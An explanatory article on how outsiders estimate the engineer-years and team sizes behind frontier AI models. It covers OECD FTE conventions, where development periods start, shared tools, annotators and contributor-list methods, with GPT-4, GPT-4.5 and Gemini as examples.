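# How engineer-years and team sizes behind frontier AI models are estimated, and how reliable the figures are

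## What an engineer-year is and where published figures come from

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The best-known families are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Building one takes computing power, data and human work. Outsiders can often roughly estimate the computing power, because chips have market prices and some developers publish how many they used and for how long. The human work is much harder to see. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, produced by more than 100 experts, concluded that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop most advanced models.

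The labor behind an AI model is usually measured in engineer-years. One engineer-year is the work of one full-time technical employee, whether engineer or researcher, for one year. Two people who each work full-time for six months make one engineer-year, and so do four who each give a quarter of their time for a year. A person-month is a twelfth of an engineer-year. Almost every engineer-year figure for a leading model is an estimate by someone outside the company, and its quality depends on what that person could observe and what they had to assume.

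### The units and the basic formula

Suppose a small company releases a model after 18 months of work. Its technical report names ten people, each of whom gave a fifth of a full-time job to the model from start to finish. On the day of release the company employs 60 people. All of the following figures are correct:

| Measure | Value | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 60 | everyone the company employs on a given date, whatever they work on |
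| Contributors | 10 | everyone whom the report or credits name, however small their part |
| Full-time equivalents (FTE) | 2 | workers, with two people at half time making one |
| Engineer-years | 3 | full-time work added up over the 18 months |
| Person-months | 36 | the same work in twelfths of a year |

The share of a full-time job that one person spends on the model is that person's FTE fraction, here 0.2. Effort is the sum, over all the people involved, of FTE fraction times years worked:

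$$E = \sum_i f_i \, t_i$$

where $f_i$ is the FTE fraction of person $i$ and $t_i$ the number of years for which they kept it up. For the invented team that is 10 × 0.2 × 1.5 = 3 engineer-years. If somebody's share changes along the way, the estimator splits their time into stretches and adds those up separately.

It is easy to leave out the fraction of time each person spent on the project, and doing so greatly inflates the estimate. Multiplying ten contributors by 1.5 years gives 15 engineer-years, five times too many, and multiplying sixty employees by 1.5 years gives 90, thirty times too many. The total also doesn't show how the team divided the work, so teams that work very differently can have the same figure. Ten people at 20% for 18 months come to 3 engineer-years, as do one lead engineer at full time and nine colleagues at about 11% each over the same period.

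An estimator first has to set a boundary, the rule for which people, tasks and months count. The months cover the development period, from the first work that counts towards the model to its release.

### The official definition

National statistical offices faced the same problem decades ago, because many people do research for only part of their working week. Their common rulebook is the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the seventh edition of a guide to measuring research and development (R&D) that the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, first agreed in 1963. It defines the full-time equivalent of R&D personnel as the working hours "actually spent on R&D" in a period, usually a calendar year, divided by the hours that a person or group conventionally works in that period. Where an office cannot survey the researchers' employers directly, it can estimate the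 figure:

$$\text{FTE} = N_{\text{full}} + \frac{H_{\text{other}}}{H_{\text{standard}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{full}}$ is the number of people who work full time on R&D, $H_{\text{other}}$ is the R&D hours of everyone else, and $H_{\text{standard}}$ is the normal hours of one full-time worker. In one of the OECD's worked examples, a person works 40% of full time, spends 60% of that time on R&D, and is active for six months. That person counts as 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12 FTE.

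The OECD treats "full-time equivalent" (FTE) and "person-years" as the same measure, which can confuse readers who know FTE from staffing plans. Suppose the invented team starts on 1 January and a full-time year is 1,800 hours. In the first calendar year, the ten people work a total of 3,600 hours, or 2 FTE. In the second, they work 1,800 hours before stopping at the end of June, so the official figure falls to 1 FTE. The two annual figures add up to the 3 engineer-years. In ordinary staffing usage, the team is 2 FTE for all 18 months, and its engineer-years accumulate over that time.

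Several of the OECD's conventions also apply to AI companies. Nobody can count for more than one FTE in a year, even an engineer who works 60-hour weeks. This keeps the unit stable but understates the hours that go into a model when staff work late. The OECD also asks offices to check whether anyone below 0.1 FTE, about 20 working days a year, made a significant contribution, since many people with a few days each can inflate the totals. It warns that counting only people whose main job is R&D underestimates the effort, while counting everyone who spent any time on it overestimates it. Treating every name on a model's author list as a full-time worker can also lead to an overestimate.

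Headcount has three official definitions: the number of people on a given date, the average over the year, and everyone who took part at any point in the year. A firm that starts the year with 40 researchers and steadily hires 30 and loses 10 has 60 at the end, about 50 on average and 70 in total. The OECD prefers the count on a given date. It also counts only people who contribute to R&D, whereas the headcounts AI companies give out usually cover the whole workforce.

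The length of a standard year varies too. Statistics Finland's *R&D in full-time equivalents (FTE)* includes an older OECD wording, listed as valid until the end of 2015, that treated a full-time year as about 35 hours a week with four to six weeks of holiday, or 1,610 to 1,680 hours. A 40-hour week with four weeks off makes 1,920 hours, and dividing the same recorded hours by 1,920 instead of 1,610 lowers the result by 16%. This matters little for estimates about AI models, because nobody outside the companies has the recorded hours.

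### How a developer makes a model

Work on a model starts long before the training run that produces it. Researchers look for changes to the model's design or training that improve its performance, test them in smaller experiments and keep those that work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's own researchers designing improvements, writing tests to measure performance, building software to try improvements at scale, catching bugs and merging successful ideas into a core training run.

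Meanwhile, other staff collect text, images and code, filter out harmful material and remove duplicates, which can take a great deal of labour. The final training run follows, the one large computation that produces the released model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this first stage of training lasts weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer then trains the model further on selected examples and on feedback about its answers, alternating training with evaluation until the results meet its specifications. Much of the feedback comes from data annotators, usually contractors, who write, rate or correct examples. To release the model, the developer builds it into a product, puts the product into service and watches for problems.

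Labour and computing needs peak at different stages of development. According to the same report, the main training stage needs large amounts of data and computing power, while later training needs a moderate amount of computing power but is "highly labour-intensive". Data generated by other models is now reducing that labour. A developer's chip-hours are therefore a poor guide to its staff-hours.

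Standard occupational categories are little help in sorting this work. O\*NET, the US government's database of jobs and their tasks, has an entry for computer and information research scientists, but the first task listed is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe the work of almost anyone in the industry. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, by the research group Epoch AI, therefore sets out its own list of six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. OpenAI has since applied the list to its researchers' use of AI tools. A count of only the people who write code leaves out much of the work in these phases.

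### Four kinds of source

Outsiders work from developers' statements, author lists, company headcounts and company accounts.

A developer's statement may be an executive's remark about the size of a team or a figure in a blog post. The speaker is in a position to know the number but seldom explains who it counts. "The team" may or may not include people who prepared the data, helped for a month, or left before release. Readers also have to guess what fraction of full time each person worked and how long development lasted. Companies also choose which numbers to disclose.

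An author list shows who took part and sometimes in what role, but not how much of each person's time the model took or for how long, and it can leave out people who did real work. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) had to assume a range for each contributor's share of a full-time job. Later writers have reused their approach. For example, *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) bases its cost estimates on theirs, including, for a few models, a labour cost based on public salary data and the number of named contributors. When two papers agree on such a figure, they may therefore be relying on the same guess.

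Headcounts give the size of a whole company or division. Epoch AI compiles a public database of them from company statements and press reports. It aims to count full-time, permanent staff and leaves out part-time data contractors, but cautions that the figures are "not necessarily measured consistently". Estimating the engineer-years spent on one model from a headcount requires assuming what share of the employees do technical work and what share of their time they spent on that model rather than on the next one, the product or long-range research.

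Company accounts record spending, so an estimator has to convert staff spending into people by dividing it by an assumed cost per employee, and then assign some of those people to one model. The most prominent recent example is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October 2026 as a step towards selling shares to the public. Auditors check the annual accounts in such a filing, so the totals are more reliable than a figure in a news story. However, financial years rarely line up with development periods, and payments for outside workers may be listed separately from salaries. The OECD's rules, for example, put employees under "labour costs" and outside R&D personnel under "other current costs".

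The FTE fraction is missing from nearly all of this evidence, and the estimate is directly proportional to it. A reader of the invented company's report who knew the ten names and the 18 months but guessed 10% instead of 20% would get 1.5 engineer-years. A guess of 40% would give 6.

A company could settle how many engineer-years a release took by publishing the working time it recorded for each project. A brief search found no frontier developer that has done this, though a longer search might find one. The closest figure comes from OpenAI, which reported that in mid-August 2026 its research organisation as a whole used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time by one AI agent, a program that carries out tasks of many steps by itself. The figure is a ratio, and readers cannot work out the number of people or hours from it. It covers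 managers and infrastructure staff as well as scientists, and OpenAI does not tie it to any one model.

Open developers, who publish their data and methods along with the model, give more detail on machine time. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI reports how long training took by the clock, because it considers a single dollar figure unrepresentative of the resources involved. The last stage of training for one version took about five days, and the team lost at least one of them to unstable equipment. The institute adds that the timeline largely reflects applying its best recipe, without the research ideas that could have lengthened it. These figures don't show how many people were working during those days or in the months of research before them.

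### Who uses the figures

People who estimate what a model costs multiply engineer-years by pay to get the labour cost. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* argues that fair pay for the people who wrote the training text would far exceed what developers spend on hardware, energy and engineering. Its engineering figure rests on a staffing estimate. Forecasters also use research labour as an input when they project how fast AI will progress.

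Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), some of whom helped to build the public models of Singapore and Switzerland, wrote *Buy versus Build an LLM* for government officials deciding whether to build their own model. They treat expertise as a main constraint, because experienced people are scarce and losing one lead architect can set a project back by months or years. Their table of 25 models lists chips, training hours and dollar costs where developers have published them, but it has no column for staff time. They also note that the published costs often cover only the final run. For budgeting, they suggest using the market value of companies that have already built a comparable model as an order-of-magnitude signal of what it takes to assemble a capable team. They concede that such a valuation reflects far more than the model. It includes investors' expectations of future earnings, for example, so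 even a rough count of engineer-years would give an official a better idea of how many people to hire.

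## Deciding which work and which people to count

An official planning a national model has to budget for people who keep the computers running, test the model and build a service around it. A forecaster who wants to know how fast AI research could speed up may count only the staff who find and test improvements. The two can reach very different totals for the same company without either making a mistake. It helps to write down which work and people count before looking for numbers, because it is tempting to choose a definition that fits whatever figures are available.

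### When the clock starts

When a company trains one model after another, there is no obvious date when development of each one began. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, is one of the few models whose timetable staff have described. In April 2025 the company published a conversation between its chief executive, Sam Altman, and three of the people who built the model. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of automatically written notes that quotes the conversation, the project started "basically two years ago", when the team knew that a big new computer cluster was coming. Work began about a year before the training run, and the researchers and the engineers responsible for the computers started collaborating much more closely six to nine months before it.

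An estimator could start the clock at any of these points, or at the start of the run itself. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 100 full-time equivalents worked on GPT-4.5 throughout and that the run began in April 2024:

| Clock starts | Months to release | Engineer-years |
|---|---|---|
| First planning, about April 2023 | 22 | 183 |
| Close collaboration, 6–9 months before the run | 16–19 | 133–158 |
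| Start of the final training run, about April 2024 | 10 | 83 |

Counting from the earliest date gives more than twice as much effort as counting from the latest. A real team is unlikely to have had 100 people on its first day, so the early months probably add less than this. For a single model, the best start date is usually the day the company first assigned somebody to it, with a low FTE figure for the months when few people worked on it.

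Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, also had to choose a time window. They matched AI companies' spending on computing in each period to the models those companies released in a period that began one quarter later. A three-month lag is tolerable for a whole company over a year, since spending on one model overlaps with spending on the next. But a count of the staff behind GPT-4.5 alone would miss most of the preparation if it used the same lag.

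### Failed runs and experiments

Researchers can't tell beforehand which ideas will work, so if a developer tries ten designs and keeps one, the staff time spent on all ten counts toward the final model. Trial runs count too. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes with longer quotations from the OpenAI conversation, includes a remark about "a number of very large de-risking runs", which are meant to expose problems before the expensive run. The people who set them up were working on GPT-4.5, so their time belongs in its total.

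Research less closely tied to one model is harder to assign. Suppose 12 engineers spend six months (6 engineer-years in total) on a new design and then drop it. If they were testing it for the next release, the effort counts toward that release. If no planned model depended on it, it was general research, and the estimator can leave it out or divide it among all the company's models. Either choice is defensible as long as the estimator states which one they made.

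Computing budgets give some idea of how much work happens outside the final training run. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only 9.6% went on the final training runs of models it released. The rest went on experiments at various scales, generating training data, basic research and other work. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research computing when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's. For OpenAI, both the total and the amount spent on final runs are estimates. For the Chinese companies, the total comes from the listing documents, and Denain and Wu estimated the amount spent on final runs from the size of each model's training run, an assumed price per chip-hour and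 an assumed efficiency.

The figures don't support applying OpenAI's tenth to labour and concluding that if the final run took 10 engineer-years, the whole model must have taken about 100. An engineer can spend an afternoon starting a run that occupies thousands of chips, or a month rewriting code that needs hardly any. In Epoch AI's interviews with eight AI researchers, participants described coming up with hypotheses as fast and implementing them as time-consuming. The hours spent on implementation need not depend on how many chips the finished experiment uses.

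Staff also keep working during a final training run. While GPT-4.5 was training, OpenAI's engineers continued to repair and speed up the system, and the expected finishing date on their status tracker moved from about two years away to "something tangible".

The computing figures support the weaker conclusion that an estimate counting only the people who worked on the final run is too low. At all three companies, most of the spending went on work other than final runs, and people had to plan that work and interpret the results. Nobody outside each company knows how large the shortfall is.

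### Dividing shared tools among models

A company's training software, data systems and clusters serve many models. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said in the recording that the team could not have trained GPT-4.5 on precisely the same software as GPT-4. No single cluster was large enough, so the engineers had to spread the training over several, and later models can reuse what they built. Suppose a system of this kind takes 30 engineer-years and serves three models, which use 60%, 30% and 10% of its computing time. There are at least three ways to divide the labour:

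| Rule | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge it all to the first model | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Divide it equally | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Divide it by computing time | 18 | 9 | 3 |

Assigning all 30 engineer-years of work on the shared system to model A shows what the company had to do before it could release anything, but understates the work behind B and C. Dividing the total by computing time gives A a fairer share, but requires data that outsiders rarely have, and nobody knows every model that will use the system until the company retires it. Equal shares are crude but easy to check. Whichever rule the estimator picks, the shares must add up to 30 engineer-years.

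Double counting is a particular risk with families of models. When a company releases both a base model and a version it trained further, Denain and Wu count the base model's computing only once. If the base model took 40 engineer-years and the later version took another 10, an estimator may fairly attribute 50 engineer-years to the later version. The total for both models is also 50, not 90, because the later version's figure already includes the base model's 40.

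Links between models can also be less visible. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model. GPT-5 didn't necessarily take less labour, and its developers presumably used much of what they had learned from GPT-4.5. If a developer uses a large model to write training examples for a smaller one, some of the labour behind the large model arguably belongs to the smaller one as well.

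Models for other purposes also have to be excluded from the total. Denain and Wu estimate that one version of Hailuo, MiniMax's video model, took about 40% of the computing for the company's final runs in 2025. Excluding the Hailuo family lowers the share of final runs in MiniMax's research computing from 22.6% to 12.2%. They warn that 12.2% is too low, because they could not remove the experiments for Hailuo from the research total.

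An AI group's headcount can also include people who didn't work on the models being studied. SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, laid off around 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, a tool for generating video and images, according to The Information's *Elon Musk's AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. Anyone using the group's headcount before the layoffs to estimate the labour behind its text models would have had to subtract these people.

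### Safety testers, product staff, managers and data centres

For staff at the edges, a workable test is whether the company could have released the same model without their work.

Safety staff who examine a model before release and send it back for changes clearly count. Those who study the risks of models that don't exist yet count only as general research, if at all. Most product staff don't count, because designing the app or handling billing doesn't change the model. Some product staff do change it, for example by collecting bad answers from users and turning them into training examples, and the hours they spend on that count.

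Managers are easy to overlook because their names seldom appear next to code, but deciding which experiments get staff and chips is research work. A manager whose ten engineers all work on one model can count in full, while a head of research who oversees five models might count as a fifth of a person for each. Any sensible rule would exclude the finance director, though a budget for a new organisation would have to include one.

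A developer that owns its data centres employs technicians and electricians, while one that rents pays for the same work through the hourly price of the chips. MiniMax, for example, uses only rented cloud services for its research. Counting everyone who works in a data centre would therefore make an owner appear to need more labour than a renter with an identical research team. A fairer comparison leaves out the people who build and maintain the premises but counts the engineers who keep the training cluster working, whoever owns it.

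Epoch AI's list of six research phases, broken down into over sixty tasks, is a good check on which work to count. The table below uses the website Envisioning's short names for the phases. The entries for Run are Epoch's subcategories, and the others are illustrations.

| Phase | Work that an estimate may leave out |
|---|---|
| Decide | choosing which experiments get staff and chips |
| Design | planning an experiment or a test that a colleague then codes |
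| Build | cleaning data, commissioning examples from annotators, maintaining tools for other teams |
| Run | monitoring training and tests in progress, keeping clusters healthy, keeping the public service reliable |
| Analyze | finding out why a run failed, judging whether an improvement is real |
| Communicate | writing internal memos, reviewing colleagues' results, preparing the technical report |

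Keeping the public service reliable is on the list of tasks, but most of that work comes after release and so falls outside the development period. Epoch considered sorting the tasks by stage of training instead, but tasks such as writing code for experiments would have appeared under several stages. For the same reason, an estimator who adds up labour stage by stage can count the people who do such tasks twice.

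Epoch compiled the list from a literature review and brainstorming, and invites corrections. The list doesn't include hours for the tasks, so a reader can use it to see that an estimate leaves out the people who monitor the runs, but not whether including them would raise the estimate by 2% or 20%.

### Making a model and making it again

As the OpenAI recording is usually quoted, Altman said that GPT-4 had taken "hundreds of people", and Alex Paino, a colleague in the conversation, said that retraining it would now take five to ten. Quoted this way, the figures seem to imply either that one of the speakers was badly wrong or that AI development had become dozens of times more efficient in two years.

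The first number may belong to a different model. In Deciphr AI's quotation, GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people and "almost all of OpenAI's effort". Automatic transcripts can contain mistakes, and *GPT 4.5* corrects one from this recording, "test laws" for "test loss". But the conversation was about how the team built GPT-4.5, so GPT-4.5 is the more likely reading.

Whichever model Altman meant, he and Paino were answering different questions:

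| | Developing a model for the first time | Retraining GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| People | hundreds | five to ten |
| What they start with | the previous model's tools and a new cluster | a recipe that works and better tools |
| What they have to do | plan, experiment, build new systems, find the faults | prepare the run, start it and watch it |
| How long it takes | about two years for GPT-4.5 | not stated |

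Much of the work on GPT-4.5 went into discoveries that nobody would need to make again. During the run, the system kept crashing, perhaps once in every hundred or thousand steps. The engineers investigated even though the crashes were rare enough to ignore, and they voted on the likely cause. The explanation with the fewest votes turned out to be correct. A simple addition function in PyTorch, a widely used free software library for AI, had a bug, and fixing it also solved several problems that had seemed unrelated. A team repeating the run would start with the fixed code and would not have to spend weeks looking for the bug.

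Neither speaker gave enough information to calculate engineer-years, but invented values can illustrate the gap. If "hundreds" means 300 people who each gave half their time for 22 months, the first development took 300 × 0.5 × 22/12 = 275 engineer-years. Five to ten people working full time for six months would take 2.5 to 5 engineer-years to repeat it. On these values, the first development took 55 to 110 times as much labour as the repetition.

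If Altman was talking about GPT-4.5, even that ratio combines the effort saved by repeating earlier work with the extra effort of attempting a much larger model, since the team was aiming for a tenfold jump over GPT-4. Isolating the saving from repetition would require knowing how much effort GPT-4 originally took.

Outsiders are also more likely to misuse the smaller number. Paino gave his estimate of five to ten people in conversation, and he was talking about people who already have OpenAI's software, data, clusters and experience. His estimate excludes the labour that went into those. A government that hired ten good engineers and gave them a budget for chips would be in a very different position, although newcomers can learn a great deal from what others have published.

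### How far back the boundary can go

GPT-4.5 could hardly have existed in its actual form without PyTorch, written mostly by people outside OpenAI, or without decades of university research on neural networks. An estimate that includes all the work a model depends on has no natural cutoff short of the beginning of the field.

An estimate posted on an online forum put the human effort spent on AI over about 75 years at 380,000 to 6.3 million person-years, with a mean of 1.5 million. Its author wanted evidence on whether there might be cleverer routes to intelligence than the current one. Spread evenly, the mean would be 20,000 people working full time every year, though the early decades had far fewer and recent years far more.

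The author wrote the model in Squiggle, a programming language for calculations with ranges. The user enters a low and a high value for the number of researchers in a given period. The program then draws many random combinations of values from the ranges and reports the spread of the results. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but the output depends on the ranges, which here were one person's judgement. A calculation also cannot determine who counts as an AI researcher, for example whether to include a statistician whose methods the field later adopted.

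A revised version shows how uncertain the numbers are. The author asked an AI model for suggestions and used another AI tool to add different growth patterns for the "AI winters", periods when funding and interest collapsed. The revision also narrowed the uncertainty about the number of researchers in the early years and the recent past. The new range was about 150,000 to 5.4 million, with a mean of 1.7 million. The low end fell by more than half, the mean rose, and the ratio between the top and bottom of the range grew from 17 to 36.

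A better count of researchers would narrow the range, but the figure still wouldn't be useful for a single model. Every model released in the same month builds on nearly the same 1.5 million person-years of work, so the figure would be about the same for a team of 20 as for a team of 2,000. Engineer-year estimates therefore normally leave out published knowledge and free software, and count only the work that the developer paid for or organised. That includes work done under contract for the developer, even by people whom another company employs.

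### Data annotators, outside experts and testers

Contractors who produce and check training data can outnumber a model's engineers. Google outsources much of this work to other companies, including GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi. The workers, known as raters, score, rewrite and test answers from Gemini and from AI Overviews, the summaries in Google's search results. Goreja described their work in the newspaper *Business Standard*, drawing on a report in WIRED.

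GlobalLogic's more specialised staff are called "super raters". Most of the early recruits were teachers, and others were writers or had doctorates in subjects such as physics. Workers told the Guardian that the number of super raters grew from 25 in 2023 to almost 2,000, in an account reproduced in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025).

If the team grew steadily to 2,000 people over two years and everyone worked full time, its average size was about 1,000 and it did roughly 2,000 years of work. Multiplying the final team size by two years would give 4,000. Neither total measures the work on a single model, because the raters worked on several versions of Gemini and on a search product. Team size can also fall quickly; Goreja reports that more than 200 raters lost their contracts in August 2025.

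xAI, by contrast, had annotators on its own staff. In September 2025 the team had 1,500 members, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off 500 Employees Tasked With Training Grok*, and was the largest in the company. That month xAI dismissed at least 500 of them, mostly generalists, and announced that it would expand its team of specialist "AI tutors" tenfold. Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok* and Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Data Annotators* both rely on the same story in Business Insider, so their agreement adds little.

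Engadget writes that xAI cut off the workers' access to its systems after telling them of their dismissal on 12 September, but promised to pay them until 30 November. For 500 full-time people, those 79 days come to about 108 person-years of paid time with no annotation work. An estimate that divides the wage bill in the company's accounts by an average salary would count all of it as labour.

Headcounts are also hard to compare between companies. xAI's would include its annotators, while Google's would leave out the people at GlobalLogic who do similar work. Specialised data-labelling firms such as Scale AI and Surge AI supply workers to several developers at once. The number of people signed up with such a firm is little help in estimating the work behind any one model, because many of them may spend only a few hours on it.

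It is safer to start from the work itself. If a project has $n$ items, $k$ people deal with each item, each of them takes $m$ minutes, and a full-time year has $H$ hours, the effort in years is

$$E = \frac{n \, k \, m}{60 \, H}$$

Developers rarely publish these quantities for a leading model, so this example uses invented values. A company wants ratings for 200,000 answers. Two people rate each answer, taking nine minutes each, so the work takes 200,000 × 2 × 9 / 60 = 60,000 hours. At 1,800 hours per full-time year, that is about 33 engineer-years if an annotator's hour counts the same as an engineer's.

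If 1,000 people share the job, each works 60 hours on average, or about 0.03 of a working year. Counting them as 1,000 full-time workers for a year would make the labor estimate about 30 times too large.

The minutes per item need the most careful estimate, because the project takes 22 engineer-years at 6 minutes and 67 at 18. Paid hours also include time not spent rating. If each of the 1,000 people spends five hours learning the instructions, that adds nearly 3 engineer-years. If the company rejects a fifth of the finished items and has to commission enough extra to end up with 200,000 good ones, the total rises from 33 engineer-years to 42.

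Difficult material takes more labour per item. Suppose the company also asks outside scientists for 2,000 original problems with worked solutions, and each takes ten hours to write and check. That is 20,000 hours, or 11 engineer-years. The set has a hundredth as many items as the rating project but takes a third as much labour. When a developer moves from generalists to specialists, as xAI said it was doing, the number of items or people can fall while the hours of skilled work rise.

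Outside testers usually add much less. If 40 specialists each spend 25 hours before a model's release trying to make it give dangerous advice, they contribute 1,000 hours, or just over half an engineer-year. This figure doesn't reflect the importance of their findings, which may delay the release by weeks.

### Whether to add annotators' time to engineers' time

One argument for counting annotators is that a developer can often use either engineers or annotators for the same task. For example, an engineer may write a program that generates practice problems, or the company may pay scientists to write them by hand. If only the engineer's hours count, the company that hires scientists appears to have built its model with less work. The type of contract is also a poor reason to leave people out, because a physicist who writes problems for Gemini through GlobalLogic may be doing the same job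 as a specialist on xAI's payroll. Leaving out outside contractors also hides a large workforce from people who want to know who builds these systems and under what conditions.

However, an engineer-year is by definition the work of a technical employee, and most rating work doesn't fit that definition. The distinction matters to forecasters because another thousand raters may improve the next model's answers but won't find better training methods. Including raters in the total could also hide the change a forecaster is looking for. If a company with 200 engineers and 1,500 annotators doubles its engineers, the combined workforce grows by only 12%.

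No estimate of the labour behind a model includes the people who made the chips, and one could also leave out the people who made a finished dataset that the developer bought. The comparison is weaker when the developer writes the instructions, checks the results every week and changes the task in response, because it is then directing the work much as it would direct its own staff.

On balance, the figures are more useful reported separately. The invented company above would report its engineers' time, then 33 engineer-years of rating and 11 of expert writing, each on its own line, and readers could add them up if they needed a total. The estimator should sort people by what they do rather than by job title. A contractor who designs automatic tests for a coding model counts as an engineer, while an xAI employee who rates jokes counts as a rater.

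## Estimating effort from author and contributor lists

Many developers end a model's technical report with a list of the people who worked on the model. This list is a better starting point for an outside estimate than the company's total headcount, because everyone on it contributed at least something to the model. The estimator still has to work out what fraction of full time each person spent on the model and how long development took.

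### From names to a cost

The calculation that later writers have reused comes from Cottier and colleagues, who estimated in 2024 what frontier models had cost to train. They worked out staff costs for four of them: OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra, and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. In its simplest form the calculation is

$$C = N \times f \times T \times w$$

where $C$ is the staff cost, $N$ the number of contributors, $f$ their average FTE fraction, $T$ the development period in years and $w$ the yearly cost of one full-time worker. The first three terms multiply to engineer-years, so a reader who doesn't need a dollar figure can stop before $w$.

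The study takes the number of contributors from the model's report. It covers researchers, engineers and managers but leaves out operations staff and data centre employees. It also leaves out the cost of acquiring training data, which presumably includes most of what developers paid annotators.

The FTE fraction is a judgement. For every model except Gemini Ultra, Cottier and colleagues assumed a median of 20% for each contributor, with a 90% interval from 5% (about one day a month) to 80% (four days a week). The interval is wide because a list of names doesn't show how much time each person spent on the model.

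The development period runs from the first experiments to publication. The paper gives no number of months for any of the four models.

To estimate pay, the study averaged figures from two salary websites, one with data on Google's software engineers and the other on AI researchers, engineers and managers at many companies. This gave $140,000 to $160,000 a year in base salary and $35,000 to $490,000 in equity, or company shares. After adding 25% to 40% of base salary for taxes and benefits, the study estimated that one full-time worker cost $210,000 to $690,000 a year, with a median of $330,000. Nearly all of the spread comes from equity, which is hard to value at a young private company. Cottier and colleagues warn that the figures may be especially unreliable for OpenAI in its earlier years.

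On these assumptions, research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of development cost, depending on the model. Without equity the range was 19% to 33%, although one passage of the paper gives 21% as the lower end. The rest was hardware and a little energy. Hardware cost here means the value the chips and servers lost while the developer was using them for experiments and the final training run. It is much smaller than the purchase price, which the study estimates at $800 million for the machines that trained GPT-4. Staff would be a far smaller share if the full purchase price were counted.

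All four models date from 2023 or earlier, and Cottier and colleagues caution against applying the staff share to later ones because they had so little data. A short search found no later estimate of the staff share for a frontier model. Epoch AI, where several of the researchers worked, has since estimated what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024, but that figure doesn't include staff.

### GPT-4 as a worked example

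The study counted 284 contributors to GPT-4. At 20% each they make about 57 full-time workers, and the engineer-years then depend on how long development lasted:

| Development period | Engineer-years | Staff cost at $330,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 57 | $19 million |
| 18 months | 85 | $28 million |
| 24 months | 114 | $37 million |

The shortest period, twelve months, is hard to believe. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI published its report in March 2023. Twelve months of development before the report would have begun in March 2022, leaving about five months for all the experiments and the final training run.

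The study's results also suggest a longer period. It estimates that GPT-4's hardware cost $90 million, including experiments. For each of the four models, hardware made up at most 64% of the total cost and staff at least 29%, so GPT-4's staff must have cost roughly $40 million or more. At $330,000 a year each, 57 people would cost $40 million after about 26 months.

The estimate of 57 full-time workers depends on what the distribution of the FTE fraction represents. Cottier and colleagues model the fraction with a log-normal distribution, in which most values are low and a few are much higher. When 90% of the values fall between 5% and 80%, the median is 20% but the average is about 28%. If the distribution describes how contributors differ from one another, the right multiplier is the average, and GPT-4 took about 80 full-time workers. If it describes uncertainty about the whole team's average,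 57 is the middle estimate. The paper can be read either way. With 80 workers, $40 million lasts about 18 months, so a period between 18 months and a little over two years fits the published results best.

### Gemini and the long author list

Google's report on the first Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), lists "Core Contributors" and "Contributors" separately. Cottier and colleagues counted 941 names in all, more than three times as many as for GPT-4. Counting each person as 20% of a full-time worker would have given a total of 188.

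They didn't think that was credible, so for this model they gave each type of contributor its own FTE fraction. The 428 people in the "Contributors" category got a median of about 1% each, or two to three working days a year. The OECD asks statistical offices to check whether somebody made a significant contribution even at ten times that level.

Counting the 428 people at 1% of full time adds about 4 full-time workers to the total, while counting them at 20% would add about 86. Over 18 months the difference is roughly 120 engineer-years, more than the whole 18-month estimate for GPT-4. Using 20% would also have raised staff from 49% of Gemini Ultra's development cost, the study's figure, to more than half. Cottier and colleagues think even 49% is unusually high, partly because Google pays less for hardware by making its own chips and partly because the contributor list is so long. They add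 that 1% may still be too high.

The list doesn't show how much of their time the 941 people spent on the work. An estimator who assumes 1% is relying on a reasonable intuition that nobody could usefully organise that many people at a fifth of their time each, but the same intuition could have led to 3% or 0.5%.

The problem has since grown. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 has 3,295 authors, according to an Ars Technica story reproduced in Slashdot's *Google Hides Secret Message In Name List of 3,295 AI Researchers*. If each author spent 20% of their working time on the project, the total would equal 659 full-time workers. At 1%, it would equal about 33. The report covers two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so estimating the effort behind either one would also require dividing the work between them.

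The order of the names doesn't help either. In many scientific fields the first author did most of the work, but the Gemini 2.5 list isn't ranked by contribution, since the initials of its first 43 names spell out "GEMINI MODELS CAN THINK AND GET BACK TO YOU IN A FLASH".

Physics papers can also have very long author lists. A 2015 paper from the teams at CERN's Large Hadron Collider had 5,154 authors. A reader commenting on the Slashdot story said such lists are long because it takes a few thousand people to build and run a detector and write the software that analyses its data. Assuming that all 5,154 spent a fifth of their time on that one paper would give an absurd estimate. Google's list may also be closer to a record of everyone who keeps a shared system running than to a list of one model's team.

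### How developers give credit

Developers credit contributors in different ways, and OpenAI has changed its own practice. Errors in the FTE fraction can therefore differ from model to model, which makes comparisons between models unreliable.

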